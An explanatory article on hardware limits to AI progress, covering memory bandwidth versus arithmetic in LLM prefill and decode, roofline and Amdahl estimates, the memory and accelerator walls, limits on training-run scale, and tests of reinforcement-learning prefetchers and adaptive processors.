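# Hardware as a limit on AI development: adaptive processors, specialised chips and the evidence on the pace of progress

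## How AI uses hardware, and how a processor can adapt

Modern AI programs consist mostly of multiplication and addition. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, holds billions of numbers called weights, and a computer has to calculate with a large share of them to produce each word of an answer. The amount of calculation a developer uses or has available is usually called compute, and it is measured in arithmetic operations or, more loosely, in chips. Chips take years to design, and making and running them takes a lot of money and electricity. Engineers therefore try to get more calculation out of each chip, and forecasters disagree about how much the supply of chips determines the pace of AI progress.

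Most of this calculation happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), programmable chips that do many calculations at once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts GPUs at roughly 80% of the revenue from AI processors. The main alternative is the specialised chip, or ASIC, which gives up flexibility to do one kind of work more efficiently. The longest-running family of ASICs for AI is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), whose core is a large grid of circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

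Besides arithmetic speed, any program is limited by how fast the machine can move data and how much data it can hold, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online book by researchers at Google DeepMind. The first of these limits, memory bandwidth, is the number of bytes per second that can move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. Manufacturers raise it by stacking memory dies, up to 16 high in the newest generation, and placing the stacks right beside the processor. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is expensive and in short supply.

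### From prompt to token

When someone types a question into a chatbot, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's weights are already stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *How to Think About TPUs*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how the chip copies a block of weights from there into a small, very fast memory on the processor, then into the arithmetic units, which multiply the weights by the numbers that represent the tokens. The chip copies the next block while that multiplication runs. After the last block, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

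A model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, so each weight read from memory is used for hundreds or thousands of tokens and the arithmetic units stay busy. Prefill also stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache, so the model does not have to process the prompt again. In decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The chip must read the weights and the cache again for every new token. It therefore does very little arithmetic for each byte it moves (engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity) and spends most of its time moving data.

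A worked problem in the same chapter calculates this limit for a model with 200 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 400 gigabytes, or 12.5 gigabytes per chip when spread over 32 TPUs. Each chip reads memory at 1.23 terabytes a second, so it needs about 10 milliseconds to read its share. Each reading produces one token for a user, who therefore gets at most 100 tokens a second, even with faster arithmetic.

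Batching many users' requests does help, because one reading of the weights serves all of them. But each conversation needs its own large cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, another chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, gives figures for Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model. Its weights take up 26 gigabytes and the cache for a single conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7, so the caches for four such conversations need more memory than the weights. Later Llama models have smaller caches by design. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token.

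Two trends have made decode matter more. The first is the rise of reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) finds that almost all of their work falls in the decode phase. The second is that arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

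### Training is a different job

The steps described so far are part of inference, which means running a finished model. Training produces the model's weights. The model predicts the next token throughout a large body of text, and after each step the software adjusts the weights to make the predictions a little better. Because the text already exists, the model can process many tokens in parallel, as it does during prefill.

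Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A 13-billion-weight model that runs in 26 gigabytes might need, during training, 40 gigabytes for the weights, 100 for the records that guide their adjustment, and about 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results, according to an estimate in *How To Scale Your Model*. Large models therefore train on thousands of chips at once. Each chip handles part of the text or part of the model, and the chips must exchange results at every step before any can continue. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the software Meta built to manage this exchange on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.

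In training runs on thousands of GPUs, the network can matter more than the chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that communication limited the training of the Apertus language model on 4,096 GPUs of the Alps supercomputer more than peak arithmetic speed did. The engineers addressed this partly with software that sent fewer, larger messages and overlapped them better with the calculation.

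The two jobs also differ in timing. Training runs for weeks, and only the total number of tokens per second matters, while a user expects a reply in seconds. A machine that suits one job may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

### What counts as a bottleneck

People in the field variously call memory, chips, electricity and researchers "the bottleneck". A resource is a bottleneck for a job if having more of it, with everything else unchanged, would make the job finish sooner.

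*Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) comes close to running this test directly by varying a chip's clock speed, which sets how fast it does arithmetic. Prefill kept getting faster as the clock speed rose, while decode stopped improving somewhere between 400 and 600 megahertz. This means arithmetic speed limited prefill throughout the range tested, but limited decode only at very low clock speeds.

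Nvidia applied the same logic to its H200. As Patel and Singh point out, the company kept the arithmetic speed of its earlier H100 and raised the memory bandwidth from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes a second. This makes a job limited only by memory bandwidth up to 43% faster, but doesn't speed up one limited only by arithmetic.

A job can have more than one bottleneck, and the size of the job can change which ones it has. One example in How To Scale Your Model has a 30-billion-weight model on 16 TPUs, with 8,192 tokens of text in each conversation. With four conversations in the batch, a step takes at least 2.5 milliseconds, practically all of it spent reading memory, and doubling the arithmetic speed would save nothing. With 256 conversations the step takes about 21 milliseconds, of which 16 go on reading caches and 5 on arithmetic. Now doubling the bandwidth saves 8 milliseconds and doubling the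 arithmetic speed saves a little over 2. Both pass the test, but one is clearly the better thing to buy. (These are idealised figures. Real chips never overlap reading and arithmetic perfectly.)

So the claim that decode is limited by memory applies to ordinary conditions. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, includes exceptions for both stages. Prefill of a 64-token prompt depends more on bandwidth than usual, and the proposed decode chips were slower than a simulated H100 at a batch of 256 requests.

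### Three moments at which hardware can fit its work

If different jobs have different bottlenecks, it makes sense to shape the hardware to the job. Engineers can do this when they design the chip, when they set it up for a particular job, or while it is running.

Designing a chip takes months to years. In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip they had designed from scratch to run language models. OpenAI (2026) says development took nine months. Tom's Hardware reports nine months to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer, and says such a chip usually takes one and a half to two years. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts whom OpenAI invited to test the chip, give about 16 months to tape-out, but they count from when the first team members were hired. By any of these counts, the designers had to guess what later models would look like.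 In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe a general mismatch in which AI methods change over months and hardware over years, so designers must plan for workloads that nobody has invented yet.

Configuration happens after the chip is made but before the job starts, and it takes seconds to hours. Google's larger TPU machines, for example, are built from cubes of 64 chips, which optical switches join in whatever arrangement a job needs. A job that needs 128 chips gets two cubes, with links that run from one edge of the block round to the opposite edge, so that messages take shorter paths. According to How To Scale Your Model, a job without these wraparound links typically spends twice as long on communication. Switching changes only the connections between chips. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) goes further, since engineers can load a new circuit into the chip itself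 after it has left the factory.

The last kind of fitting happens during the run, over nanoseconds to milliseconds. An adaptive processor changes its own settings or circuits to suit the program it is running. The most common adjustment is dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), which lowers a chip's clock speed and voltage to save power or raises them to gain speed. Decode is an obvious place to use it because, if a faster clock doesn't generate tokens any faster, a slower one can save electricity with little loss of speed.

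A GPU takes time to change its clock speed, and if a phase of the program ends before the new speed takes effect, the switch adds overhead with no benefit. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) describes a way to measure this delay. A program repeats one tiny piece of work, asks the GPU for a new clock speed, and measures how long it takes until the repetitions run at the new pace. The delays differed significantly between the GPUs tested, and switching between some pairs of speeds was so slow that a controller should avoid it. Manufacturers do not publish these delays, according to *DEFT* (2026), which presents a system that schedules work and clock speeds together across several GPUs. The system therefore uses a separate model of the delay for each type of GPU to judge whether a change is worth making.

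Fitting a processor to its workload earlier can allow larger changes, because a designer can remove whole circuits that a controller can only slow down. Those earlier changes are also harder to undo.

### Three speeds that are easy to confuse

"Hardware is getting faster" can mean that one chip does a given job more quickly or that more compute exists in total. People also infer from either of these that AI research is advancing faster, meaning that researchers are finding and building better systems more quickly. Chip speed, total compute and the pace of research are separate quantities, and they change at different rates.

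*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Better chips explain only part of that growth, and the rest came from buying more of them. The same was true of the biggest machines over a longer period. The compute behind the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes this mainly to larger supercomputers. Growth in total compute can also slow while chips keep improving. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

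How much compute exists depends on the task it is measured for. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw arithmetic capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

There are several reasons a faster chip may not speed up research, including that it may be designed for other work. OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training new models, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Moving customers onto Jalapeño could free GPUs for experiments, but managers would have to decide to use them that way, and customers have a strong claim on new capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research compute, which a laboratory spends on experiments and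 development, and serving users.

Research compute also does less arithmetic than its cost suggests. Chips stand idle between experiments and while researchers deal with failed jobs or bugs, so research tends to use GPUs less fully than a model's final training run, Epoch AI notes. Faster chips do not shorten this idle time. In a hypothetical seven-day experiment, the chips run for three days and the team spends the other four on setting up, fixing errors and interpreting the results. Chips twice as fast would cut the total to five and a half days, allowing the team to run only about 27% more experiments.

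That calculation assumes that the team runs one experiment at a time. With faster chips it could also run several at once, or larger ones, and the gain might then be well above 27%. Research can also speed up without new hardware, when someone finds a method that gets the same result from less compute. Whether a laboratory would use extra compute well depends on what it is short of. The bottleneck test applies to laboratories as well as chips, and would involve giving the researchers more compute, changing nothing else, and seeing whether better systems arrive sooner.

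## What calculation shows about where a chip's time goes

Engineers can often predict a chip's bottleneck before running a program, using the chip's peak arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth and a count of the program's work. The standard way to combine these is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson formalised in 2009, according to ZeroEntropy's *Arithmetic Intensity*.

Suppose a program performs F operations and moves Q bytes between the memory and the arithmetic units. On a chip with peak arithmetic speed P and bandwidth B, the operations take at least F/P seconds and the transfers at least Q/B. If the chip does both at once, the run lasts as long as the slower of the two. If it can't overlap them at all, the run lasts for their sum, which is at most twice as long. Engineers usually assume full overlap, because good software comes close to it. Dividing F by the longer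 time gives the speed:

attainable speed = the lesser of P and B × F/Q

F/Q is the arithmetic intensity. On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises to P and then stays flat. The corner is at an intensity of P/B, called "machine balance" in the slides of ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory. More bandwidth increases speed only below that intensity, where a faster arithmetic unit makes no difference.

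How To Scale Your Model puts the point at which the limit on the speed of Google's TPU v5e switches from memory to arithmetic at 240 operations per byte read. Whether a language model reaches that ratio depends mainly on how many tokens the chip processes each time it reads the weights. Each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the number of operations per byte roughly equals the number of tokens. With fewer than about 240 tokens in a batch, memory limits the v5e's speed.

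### One decode step, worked through

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights might run on a chip that reads 8 terabytes a second from memory and performs 4.5 quadrillion operations a second. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read all 70 billion bytes, which takes 8.75 milliseconds. The 140 billion arithmetic operations take 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units work for less than half a percent of the time needed to produce the token.

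If other users' requests share the same reading, the arithmetic takes longer but the reading time stays the same. The two times are equal at about 280 requests (8.75 divided by 0.031). Up to that point, extra users add almost no time.

Storing each number in fewer bytes lowers this threshold only if the arithmetic doesn't speed up by as much. How To Scale Your Model calculates that on the v5e, using one-byte weights with two-byte arithmetic lowers the threshold from 240 tokens to 120, because the chip has half as much to read. If the arithmetic also uses one-byte numbers, it runs twice as fast. The whole job then finishes sooner, but the threshold rises back to 243 because reading and calculating have sped up by about the same factor.

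The example so far leaves out each conversation's key-value cache. Patel and Singh calculate its size in bytes by multiplying together the number of layers, key-value heads (the parts of each layer that store context) and tokens, then multiplying by the size of each head and by four, because each position has two stored values of two bytes each. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. The table adds caches of 1.3 gigabytes to the example.

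| Requests in the batch | Reading weights | Reading caches | Arithmetic | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.75 ms | 0.16 ms | 0.03 ms | 112 |
| 32 | 8.75 ms | 5.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 72 |
| 280 | 8.75 ms | 45.5 ms | 8.7 ms | 18 |

With 280 requests, the chip now spends 54 milliseconds on a step, and total output is about 5,200 tokens a second instead of the 32,000 from the simple calculation. Adding more requests doesn't make arithmetic the limit, because each one adds 0.16 milliseconds of reading and only 0.03 of calculation. For this model and chip, arithmetic can become the limit only if conversations stay under about 800 tokens. The batch of 280 probably wouldn't fit in memory anyway, since it needs some 430 gigabytes and eight of the largest HBM3E stacks that Ma and Patterson list hold about 410.

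This is why, according to imec's *What is your GPU*, a single chat session barely loads a GPU but a few long coding sessions strain it. At 128,000 tokens, reading two conversations already takes longer than reading the model's weights.

The other omission is traffic between chips. When two chips share a multiplication, each computes part of every result and sends it to the other. How To Scale Your Model applies the roofline to this case by substituting the link between the chips for the memory. With a link of 45 gigabytes a second, the arithmetic takes longer than the transfer only if the matrix is more than about 8,755 numbers wide along the side the chips divide. This threshold does not depend on the batch size, so adding users would not compensate for a slow link.

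Messages are also small during decode, so Ma and Patterson argue that the delay before a message arrives matters more than the link's bandwidth. *LIMINAL* (2025), a mathematical model of decode, includes such delays. It represents a language model as a chain of steps, each with an amount of data, an amount of arithmetic and a need to synchronise, and calculates how fast decode would run on chips that may not exist yet.

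### The memory wall

The 280 in the example depends on the chip. It tends to be higher on newer chips because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Engineers call the resulting limit the memory wall. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the trend from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. If both trends hold, the intensity a program needs to use a new GPU fully doubles about every two and a half years.

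Some of the reasons lie in how manufacturers make memory. Ma and Patterson report that high-bandwidth memory became 35% more expensive per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks are harder to build. Ordinary DDR4 memory became cheaper by both measures from 2022 to 2025. The capacity of individual memory dies is also growing more slowly. A fourfold increase used to take three to six years, but the one that began in 2014 will take more than ten.

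Moving data also uses energy. Patel and Singh cite figures for an older manufacturing process in which fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. Even if a program could overlap all its memory traffic with arithmetic, so that the traffic added no time, it would still use energy to move the data.

Memory bandwidth is still rising. A stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, carries up to 2,048 gigabytes a second, compared with 1,254 for HBM3E. But this speeds up only jobs limited by memory bandwidth, and prefill mostly isn't. For a 2,000-token prompt, the example chip needs 8.75 milliseconds to read the weights once and about 62 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so it would finish just as soon with a seventh of its bandwidth. Decode with 32 conversations is limited by memory, and would take no longer if the chip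 had a fourteenth of its arithmetic speed.

A chip for prefill could therefore use cheaper memory, and a chip for decode could leave out many arithmetic circuits, or cut its memory traffic by keeping more data on the processor. Operators already often run the two phases on separate servers, according to Ma and Patterson, although both have usually used general GPUs or TPUs. Splitting the phases adds a delay because the cache must travel from one machine to the other. Over a link of 45 gigabytes a second, the 1.3-gigabyte cache in the example would take about 29 milliseconds, which is a small delay for a long answer but noticeable for a reply of a few words.

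### How much a faster part can gain

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Under Amdahl's law, if a part takes a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

If a program spends 90% of its time waiting for memory and 10% calculating, an adaptive processor that tripled the arithmetic speed would cut a 100-second run to 93.3 seconds, making the program about 7% faster. Infinitely fast arithmetic would make it only 11% faster. Halving the wait would cut the run to 55 seconds, making the program about 80% faster. Slowing the arithmetic units would save electricity, since power rises with clock speed and with the square of the voltage.

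These figures assume that the chip does not calculate while it waits. If waiting and calculating overlapped perfectly, tripling the arithmetic speed would save no time, so 7% is a high estimate of the gain.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses Amdahl's law to estimate how much better transistors speed up AI. It divides the work into operations limited by arithmetic, by bandwidth and by delays. Moving a chip design from a 12-nanometre manufacturing process to a 3-nanometre one would make the arithmetic-limited operations up to 14.5 times as fast. It would not speed up the bandwidth-limited ones, because a designer can attach the same memory to either chip. Overall, language models would run at most 2.9 times as fast, whereas the usual reading of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would suggest eight times.

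The article checks this method on two Nvidia GPUs, the V100 and its successor, the A100. The formula predicted that the language model BERT would run 2.3 times as fast on the newer chip, and it ran 2.1 times as fast. For a recommendation system, the predicted speedup was 1.8 times and the measured speedup was 1.2 times. Of the six predictions for whole programs, five were too high and one was exactly right, so an estimate of this sort is best read as an upper limit.

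The time a chip spends adapting has to be subtracted from the time the adaptation saves. *The Configuration Wall* (2025) extends the roofline with a third limit: how quickly the main processor can send settings to a specialised one, and how much work gets done per setting. Each added option makes the chip more useful but gives the main processor more settings to send, so a more reconfigurable chip can be slower overall unless the software reduces that overhead. In the 90% example, tripling the arithmetic speed saves 6.7 units of time out of 100, so reconfiguring cancels the whole benefit if it takes 6.7 units. Halving the memory wait would still save time with more than six times that overhead.

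### The accelerator wall

Specialisation may have its own limit. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) tried to work out how much of the progress in specialised chips came from better transistors and how much from better designs. They used the data sheets of 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip should be, given its size, power and manufacturing process. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model attributed to transistors. The result, which they called the chip specialisation return, measures what designers achieved with a given size, power and manufacturing process.

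Design contributed little to recent gains in Bitcoin-mining chips, which repeat one fixed calculation. Their speed per unit of area rose 510-fold, with better transistors accounting for a factor of 307 and design for a factor of 1.7. The pattern was similar for gaming on GPUs, where frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold between architectures but design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. The large gains from specialised mining chips came when miners first switched to them, which can happen only once.

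The exception was neural networks, where the specialisation return for two image-recognition networks on FPGAs (rewirable chips) rose up to sixfold. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected the return to level off. They argue more generally that there are only so many ways to arrange a fixed calculation on a fixed number of transistors, so once designers have found the good ones, further progress has to come from the transistors.

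The projection assumed that transistors would stop improving after the 5-nanometre process and extrapolated from the best existing chips. Under those assumptions, neural networks on FPGAs could gain another 2.1- to 3.4-fold in speed, and Bitcoin miners another 2- to 20-fold. The second range is wide because the result depends heavily on the curve fitted to the data.

The 5-nanometre assumption no longer holds. Patel and Singh note that Amazon's Trainium3, a 3-nanometre AI chip, began shipping in December 2025. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving from 5 to 3 nanometres shrinks a circuit's area by about a third, but cuts the cost per transistor by only 4% and doesn't reduce power.

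Manufacturers have also found room for improvement beyond the single chip. Nvidia has joined several dies in one GPU since its Blackwell generation of 2024, which gets around the limit on die size. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff had themselves recommended looking at packaging and new kinds of memory.

The assumption that the calculation stays fixed fits AI less well than Bitcoin. Model designers keep changing what the chip has to compute, and they have accepted numbers with fewer and fewer bits, which makes arithmetic faster on the same silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains from shorter numbers can continue, and the newest GPUs already support 4-bit numbers. *Defying Moore* is more optimistic about design, and argues from its own modelling that a specialised 12-nanometre chip could outperform Nvidia's 5-nanometre H100.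 Both positions could be right for a while, because general-purpose GPUs may leave a lot of performance unused even if the total available is finite.

### How large a training run can get

Developers can train bigger models by adding chips, but calculation suggests that this also has a limit. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) asked how much arithmetic a three-month training run could contain before moving data became the main problem. An experiment would take millions of GPUs, so they built a mathematical model and used it to search for the best way to divide the work.

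Splitting a matrix multiplication among more chips gives each chip a smaller piece. Halving every side of a piece cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the arithmetic intensity, which is the ratio of arithmetic to data moved, halves. An H100 working with one-byte numbers needs square matrices about 900 numbers on a side to keep its arithmetic units fully used. With smaller matrices, those units are idle part of the time while data arrives from memory. Developers could compensate by processing more text in each training step, but beyond a certain batch size the additional text hardly improves the step.

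The efficiency of H100s with ordinary networking starts to drop noticeably in training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. That was roughly a hundred times the size of the largest training run of 2024 and, at the growth rate of the time, about three years away. Faster networks already on sale could raise this threshold to around 10³⁰ operations.

Delays set a harder limit, because some parts of training must happen one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model of 100 blocks, each with two multiplications in each direction, and assume that each multiplication and its communication take at least 9 microseconds. One training step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips are used, so about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens of text a step and 20 tokens for each weight, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion weights, and training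 it takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

The result is very sensitive to these assumptions. Doubling the batch size, or halving the number of layers, quadruples the limit. Under a more optimistic rule for how batch sizes can grow, the point where efficiency starts to drop rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³, more than 100,000 times higher. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that researchers have paid this question little attention given how much depends on it.

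The estimate assumes 20 training tokens for each weight, but Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 for each weight. Training a smaller model on more text takes more sequential steps, and with everything else unchanged, the same formula gives a limit about ten times lower. Developers have also turned to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The estimate for these models on H100s is higher, at 7 × 10²⁸ operations before efficiency drops, but it assumes that each token goes to a single "expert", and many current models use several.

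Newer chips don't necessarily stay efficient at larger scales. In the simulations, the H100 lost efficiency at a slightly smaller scale than the older A100 because its arithmetic was roughly three times as fast, while the network between machines was only twice as fast. Connecting all the GPUs at the speed of the links inside one machine would raise this threshold for the H100 about 20-fold, cutting every delay to a tenth would raise it about fivefold, and doing both would raise it about 2,500-fold.

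Cost may become the limit sooner, since a training run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. The model also assumes that no chip ever fails, which is optimistic for a cluster of millions of chips.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Roofline calculations tend to overestimate speed because they start from peak speeds. How To Scale Your Model reports that H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their advertised arithmetic speed, while TPUs can get close to 95%. The byte count can also be wrong. According to the ATPESC slides, the amount of data a program requests can differ greatly from the amount that comes from main memory, because caches (small memories on the chip) supply some of it.

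Some delays come from neither arithmetic nor bandwidth. For some very small multiplications, *Defying Moore* predicted a 1.6-fold gain from the newer GPU but measured 1.2. In its critique of *LIMINAL*, *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) puts the model's average error against measurements on an H100 at 14.3%, which is surprisingly good for such a simple model. It also points out that *LIMINAL* ignores competition for access to memory and assumes a fixed 4-microsecond delay for starting each piece of GPU code, though this delay varies a lot in practice. An error of 14% hardly matters when choosing between two kinds of memory, but it's twice the 7% gain from tripling the arithmetic speed in the example above.

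Two programs can have the same average arithmetic intensity over a whole run even though one alternates between calculating and waiting every few microseconds and the other every few seconds. An adaptive processor that takes a millisecond to change its settings could help only the second program. To tell them apart, engineers have to record the programs as they run.

Calculation also treats the program as fixed, though developers can redesign it. GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, needs 19.3 gigabytes of cache for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B is 2.5 times smaller, but its cache is about 15 times smaller, largely because groups of its attention heads share one set of stored values. DeepSeek's models compress the stored values instead and need roughly a tenth of the cache of the older design. Patel and Singh regard these changes as a response to limited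 bandwidth. A forecast based on GPT-3's design would have been right about the bottleneck but would have greatly overestimated how much memory later models would need.

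## Tests of processors that adjust or rewire themselves while running

Calculations can put an upper limit on how much a processor gains by adapting, but finding the actual gain requires running programs on an adaptive design. Computer architects have mostly done this by simulating ordinary central processors (CPUs) that learn to manage their own memory traffic. The startup NextSilicon has built a physical chip, Maverick-2, that changes the connections between its arithmetic units while a program runs. Sandia National Laboratories, which develops and maintains US nuclear weapons, has been testing 128 of these chips.

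### A prefetcher that learns

A CPU keeps recently used data in its caches. When a program needs data that isn't there, the CPU can wait hundreds of cycles for main memory. A prefetcher shortens the wait by predicting which data the program will need next and fetching it in advance. Wrong predictions waste memory bandwidth and push useful data out of the cache.

Most prefetchers follow rules that their designers set in advance, such as always fetching the next block. Bera (2026), in *Mitigating the Memory Bottleneck with Machine Learning-Driven and Data-Aware Microarchitectural Techniques*, argues that these rules make too little use of the large amount of information about the running program that passes through a processor. The thesis covers Pythia, a prefetcher first published in 2021 that uses reinforcement learning. In this trial-and-error method, a controller gets a numerical reward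 for each action and shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards.

Each time the program requests data, Pythia describes the situation by two features. One combines the instruction that made the request with the distance from the previous address, and the other is the sequence of the last four distances. Pythia then picks one of 16 actions: fetch the block at one of 15 set distances from the current one, or fetch nothing. Each action has a value, Q, in each situation, and Pythia usually takes the action with the highest Q. About once in 500 times it picks at random, in case another action is better. A table of Q for every situation and action would be far too large for a chip, so Pythia keeps a compressed table for each feature and uses the higher of the two values.

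Pythia assigns the reward later, so it stores each action in a queue, along with the address it fetched and a mark showing whether the data have arrived. If the program then requests that address, the action earns 20 points, or 12 if the data are still on their way. If the entry leaves the queue before that happens, the prediction was useless and the action loses 8 points, or 14 when memory traffic is heavy. Fetching nothing loses 4 points normally but only 2 in heavy traffic, which makes Pythia more cautious when bandwidth is scarce.

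After each reward, Pythia updates the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next situation and a′ the action Pythia selected in it. The constants γ and α, set to 0.556 and 0.0065, determine how much later rewards count and how far a single experience moves the value, respectively.

Suppose an action with a Q of 10 earns 20 points, and the next action has a Q of 12. The term r + γ Q(s′, a′) comes to 26.7, and Q moves 0.65% of the way towards that value, from 10 to about 10.11. If the same prefetch had been useless in heavy traffic, Q would have dropped to about 9.89. Each event changes Q so little that a pattern has to recur many times before Pythia behaves differently.

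Pythia's designers compared it in simulation with MLOP and Bingo, two of the best hand-designed prefetchers of the time. They used 150 traces (recordings of the instructions a program executed) from standard CPU benchmarks, graph processing and cloud services. A single core ran 3.4% faster with Pythia than with MLOP and 3.8% faster than with Bingo. The advantage grew to 7.7% and 9.6% with twelve cores, and to 16.9% and 20.2% with scarce memory bandwidth. Pythia needs 25.5 kilobytes of storage and adds about 1% to the area of a desktop processor.

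### Other learned controllers

The approach dates from 2008, when Ipek, Mutlu and colleagues published *Self-Optimizing Memory Controllers*. A memory controller decides the order in which main memory serves waiting requests. Their controller received one point each time it scheduled a command that moved data, and nothing for the preparatory commands in between, so it learned to keep the connection to memory busy. On a simulated four-core processor, parallel programs ran 19% faster on average, and up to 33% faster, than with a leading conventional controller. The learning circuits used about 32 kilobytes of storage.

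Fifteen years later, Gerogiannis and Torrellas (2023) showed in *Micro-Armed Bandit* that such a controller can be tiny. Their design drops the description of the situation and keeps one score for each of a few prefetcher settings. It measures how many instructions the processor completes per cycle under each setting and favours the one that has done best recently. This takes about 100 bytes, less than a two-hundredth of what Pythia needs. In simulation it performed about as well as Pythia, and beat MLOP by 2.3% and Bingo by 2.6%. Pythia's advantage therefore probably comes more from being able to adapt at all than from its detailed record of the program. The same controller could also choose which of the threads sharing a core should fetch instructions next, where it gained 2.2% over an earlier method.

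A prefetcher that learns can still slow a processor down. In *Athena*, Bera, Lang and colleagues (2026) ran Pythia on 100 memory-intensive workloads with a bandwidth of 3.2 gigabytes a second, about what each core gets in many data-centre processors. Compared with using no prefetcher, Pythia slowed down 40 of the workloads, by 11.6% on average. This is compatible with the 2021 results, in which Pythia did especially well when bandwidth was scarce, because those results compared it with other prefetchers.

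For programs like these, a simpler prediction can work better. An off-chip predictor only predicts whether a request will miss all the caches and go to main memory. If so, the processor contacts main memory immediately, without waiting for the cache search to fail. In one program with very irregular memory use, the predictor was right 84% of the time, while only 29% of Pythia's prefetches were accurate. The predictor made that program 10.3% faster, while Pythia made it 10.5% slower. But in programs where prefetching works, it saves more time, with an average gain of 16.0% against 5.9% for the predictor. Simply switching both on gives a gain of 4.7% across all 100 workloads, but leaves the 40 difficult ones 11.2% slower than with neither.

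Athena is a controller that learns when to use each of the prefetcher and the predictor. After each stretch of execution, it checks how accurate they have been and how busy the memory is, then switches either of them on or off and sets how aggressively to prefetch. Its main novelty is its reward. Micro-Armed Bandit's reward depends only on instructions per cycle, which can rise just because the program has reached an easier part. Athena's reward separates measurements that its own actions affect, such as cache misses, from those that mostly depend on the program, such as wrongly predicted branches. In the low-bandwidth test, Athena made programs 5.0% faster on average than Micro-Armed Bandit did, and in three other cache designs it beat the next-best method by 5.2% to 7.0%. It needs 3 kilobytes of storage per core, in addition to what the prefetcher and predictor use.

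Most real processors have many cores, each with its own prefetcher. Siddiqui and Wu (2025), in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning Prefetching Architecture for Multicore Systems*, simulated Pythia on four cores and found performance about 10% lower than on one core. This was partly because 15 to 20% of the cores' prefetch requests were duplicates. Letting the cores share what they had learned improved speed by about 12% when bandwidth was scarce. The comparison covers only a few programs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but duplicate requests are a plausible problem for any design in which each core learns alone.

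### What perfect switching would gain

In *Beyond Static Policies*, Zhang, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured how much a perfect controller could gain, whereas studies usually compare a new controller with older ones. They took two good options for each of three parts of the memory system (the data prefetcher, the instruction prefetcher and the rule for clearing out the cache) and simulated all eight combinations on 49 standard benchmark traces. They cut each trace into ten phases of 20 million instructions and picked the fastest combination for every phase in hindsight.

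The best single combination, left on all the time, was on average only 1.33% slower than this ideal. Having good components mattered far more than switching between them: the ideal was 30% faster than a system with a basic prefetcher and a basic clearing rule. In 18 of the 490 phases, however, the fixed combination lost more than 10%, and those phases came from eight different benchmarks.

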